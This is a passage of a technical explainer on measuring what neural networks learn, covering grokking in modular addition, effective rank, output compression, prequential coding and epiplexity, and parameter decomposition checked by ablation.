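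- If you reorder the hidden neurons at random, the diagonals break up and the block-based score should lose most of its advantage, although both networks still compute the same functions.

A score that fails this test is unlikely to detect rules in trained networks, where noise makes the task harder. Passing is weaker evidence that the score would work on trained networks, because compiled weights differ greatly from trained ones. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim note that the clarity of compiled weights comes from the compiler, not from training. Networks written directly by language models are just as unusual. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) describes one in which only 815 of 20,486 weights are non-zero, and some are as large as 1,000. You could make the test more realistic by rotating and rescaling the compiled weights, adding noise in unused directions, and then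 training the network further on the same function.

### Dating a mechanism in modular addition

Grokking networks provide a more natural test, because researchers have worked out the algorithm that some of them learn. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, describes how Nanda and colleagues found trigonometric identities in networks trained on modular addition. With modulus 113, such a network stores each number a as cos(ωa) and sin(ωa), where ω = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. It then uses identities such as

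cos(ω(a + b)) = cos(ωa) cos(ωb) − sin(ωa) sin(ωb).

The score for each possible answer c is proportional to cos(ω(a + b − c)), which is largest only when c is the correct sum. Adding these scores for several values of k widens the gap between the correct answer and the others.

Each frequency k needs two directions in the embedding, one for the cosine and one for the sine, so a clean network using four frequencies should have an effective rank of about 8. In Truong's addition networks with a fixed norm, the final rank was about 4 to 12 wherever generalization was complete, which would fit two to six frequencies. With ordinary weight decay, the median was about 18, which would fit nine. Counting the frequencies in those same networks would test the score's value, not just whether it falls.

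Because the algorithm is known, researchers can also test claims about when a mechanism formed. Nanda and colleagues divided training into memorization, the gradual formation of the trigonometric circuit, and a cleanup phase in which regularization removes the memorized part. The circuit was already growing while test accuracy was low. *ExPLAIND* (2025) revisited these stages by ablation, which means removing parts of a network and measuring the effect. The network it studied fitted its training data by about step 800 and reached 100% test accuracy at step 1,939.

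Effective rank drops much too late to show when the circuit formed. In Truong's networks with a fixed norm, the embedding took a median of 18,000 steps after generalization to finish compressing, about as long as the networks had taken to generalize. Truong contrasts this with work by Sivasankar, in which a measure of the trigonometric circuit reached its final level about 1,700 steps before generalization. The experiments used different networks, so the two intervals aren't directly comparable. But the order, with the circuit first and compression last, fits the account of Nanda and colleagues, and the rank score probably responds mostly to cleanup.

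Measuring the score at the moment of generalization can also hide differences between networks. In two of Truong's settings, the effective ranks were 46 and 48 at that point. With further training, the rank fell to about 42 in one setting and about 12 in the other.

Architecture also changes when the rank falls. In a transformer without layer normalization, 87% of the fall had happened by the time the network generalized. Adding only layer normalization reduced this to 25%. Truong used few seeds for this comparison, so the exact figures are uncertain. Even so, a sudden drop in rank at a checkpoint is weak evidence that a new mechanism formed then. Measuring the suspected mechanism directly, then removing it to see how the network's behavior changes, gives much stronger evidence.

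### Scoring the outputs

You can avoid the problem of equivalent weights by scoring the network's outputs. For a small enough network, you can list every input in a fixed order, write the outputs as one long string and compress it. Lempel–Ziv complexity, the basis of many file compressors, cuts the string into pieces that haven't appeared earlier and counts them. A simpler string has fewer pieces.

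*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) uses this measure for networks with a few binary inputs, typically seven. Seven inputs have 128 possible combinations, so 128 output bits describe the whole function. The paper samples random weights 100 million times and scores each resulting function to estimate how often the architecture produces functions of each complexity before training.

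Transforming the network without changing its function can't change this score, but the score now depends on the order in which the inputs are listed. If you list the answers to addition modulo 113 row by row, each row is the previous one shifted by one place, and a compressor can exploit that. In a random order, the same answers look to a compressor like about 87,000 bits of noise. The score also doesn't measure how confident the network is.

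The larger problem is that most networks have too many possible inputs to list, such as every photograph or every paragraph. You would have to choose a sample, and the network could behave quite differently on other inputs. Modular addition has few enough inputs to list them all, which makes it a good task for comparing output complexity with weight scores. A network that has only memorized its training examples should produce a complicated table of answers, because its answers to unseen sums follow no simple pattern.

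### Coding the data as the model learns

Prequential coding measures how much a model takes in during training. A sender and a receiver start with identical untrained models. The sender encodes the next piece of data using the model's current predictions, and then both train on it, so their models stay the same. The total code describes both the data and the final model. To estimate the model's share, you subtract the number of bits the final model would need for the same data:

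model information ≈ Σ [log₂ 1/Pᵢ(zᵢ) − log₂ 1/P_final(zᵢ)],

where Pᵢ(zᵢ) is the probability the model gave to item zᵢ just before training on it. This is the area between the loss curve and its final value. If the loss starts at 5 bits per token and decays exponentially toward 3, with a time constant of 100 million tokens, the area is 200 million bits, or 25 megabytes.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, use this to estimate epiplexity, the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. They consider all programs P that can predict the data X within a time limit, and choose the one that minimizes

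length of P + expected value of log₂ 1/P(X).

The length of that program is the epiplexity, and the second term is the remaining randomness. The output of a good pseudo-random generator has almost no epiplexity for an observer with limited computing power, because it looks like noise without the seed.

Finzi and colleagues give two reasons why the area under the curve isn't a rigorous estimate. The area is the difference between two upper bounds, so it needn't be an upper bound itself. And the identity that justifies the subtraction holds for Kolmogorov complexity but not for programs with a time limit.

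The estimate also depends on how fast the model learns. If a poor learning rate makes the loss in the example take twice as long to fall, the estimate doubles to 50 megabytes, even if the final model is the same. Finzi and colleagues reduce this problem by optimizing the training settings. The method also assumes that the model hasn't seen each item before, but networks in grokking experiments go through the same examples many times, so the training loss curve would mix learning with memorization.

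The requential code of Qiu and colleagues, which records only the teacher's picks, is more rigorous and has passed a test with a known answer. They trained models on 5 billion tokens each of random strings, repeating strings, images and text. A model can learn very little from either kind of string, and the code correctly gave both a low value. It gave images a higher value and text the highest. An ordinary prequential code, without the subtraction, gave similar values for random strings, images and text because it also records the random content. The size of a quantized weight file can't distinguish the datasets either.

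A simple function can still have high epiplexity. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict cellular automata, which are rows of cells that update according to a fixed rule. An 8-bit number specifies each rule, so all of these functions have very short programs. Rule 15 produces simple patterns, and rule 30 produces output that the models couldn't predict at all. Both had low epiplexity. Rule 54 had high epiplexity because the models kept finding partial patterns in it. So a high value can mean that a model has learned many useful shortcuts for a function that can be written in one line of code.

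### Did the network memorize or find a rule?

Urdshals and colleagues explain why people expect compressibility to answer this question. Memorizing should use a large fraction of the weights and a general solution only a small fraction, so a network that generalizes should tolerate more compression. In experiments by DeMoss and colleagues, compressed size rose and then fell, which fits this explanation, but test accuracy had already shown which networks generalized.

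The score would be more useful where no test data exist, but it can easily fail there. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (Prakash and Martin, 2026) compared several measures in networks that generalized and later fell back to chance on new examples. The weight norm, the entropy of the weights, the sparsity of the internal signals and a measure of circuit complexity all tracked the original transition to generalization, but none of them detected the later collapse. Someone with only those measures could easily have concluded that the network still had the rule it had learned.

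Their count of outliers in shuffled layers did detect the collapse, but it can't show what any one outlier does. When they removed outliers one at a time and measured the change in test error, some turned out to be harmful, some were useful and some made no difference. Removing detected outliers during further training raised one network's test accuracy from 50.3% to 64.5%. Ordinary training reached 50.8%, and a matched change to the largest weights reached 58.9%. They also found many outliers in two large open models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, but haven't tested whether those affect generalization, so it would be premature to call either model overfitted.

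A low score alone is weak evidence that a network found a rule. The evidence is much stronger if the network also performs well on held-out data and the random-label control scores clearly higher.

### Does the network split into simple parts?

Parameter decomposition tries to find the parts directly. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced a version that minimizes "mechanistic description length", and *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) made the approach more practical. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces of rank 1:

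W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The pieces must add up to the original weights, and the network should need as few of them as possible for any one input. A singular value decomposition also splits a matrix into rank-1 pieces, but it works on one layer at a time and ignores how later layers use the output. It also can't give more pieces than the matrix's rank, although a layer can contain more mechanisms than that. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes a related method that reconstructs gradients instead of weights.

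The independent check is ablation. If some pieces are unnecessary for an input, you should be able to remove any combination of them, fully or partly, without changing the output. If two large pieces cancel each other out, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one ruins the output, so the split doesn't reflect how the network works.

Random combinations can miss such cases. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, therefore searched for the combinations that do the most damage and trained the decomposition to withstand them. They applied this to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. Many of the pieces had recognizable roles, and some attention computations were spread over several heads. They also used the pieces to edit by hand how the model predicts emotions, and the model changed predictably. Editing is a stronger test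 than checking for a good reconstruction, because the edit could have failed or had unexpected effects.

These results support the claim that a small part of the model's weights is enough to explain its output on a given input. They don't show that the split is the only possible one, and the training procedure explicitly rewards using few pieces. Earlier versions of the method recovered the known mechanisms of toy models, a kind of test that mostly hasn't been done for weight scores.

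A network can also split into simple parts without having learned a rule. In the compiled table of 256 random answers, each input uses one hidden neuron, and you can remove the other 255 in any combination without affecting the output. This network would pass the ablation test perfectly, even though every part is a memorized answer. To distinguish a learned rule from memorized answers, you have to check what the parts compute and whether the same part handles inputs the network has never seen.
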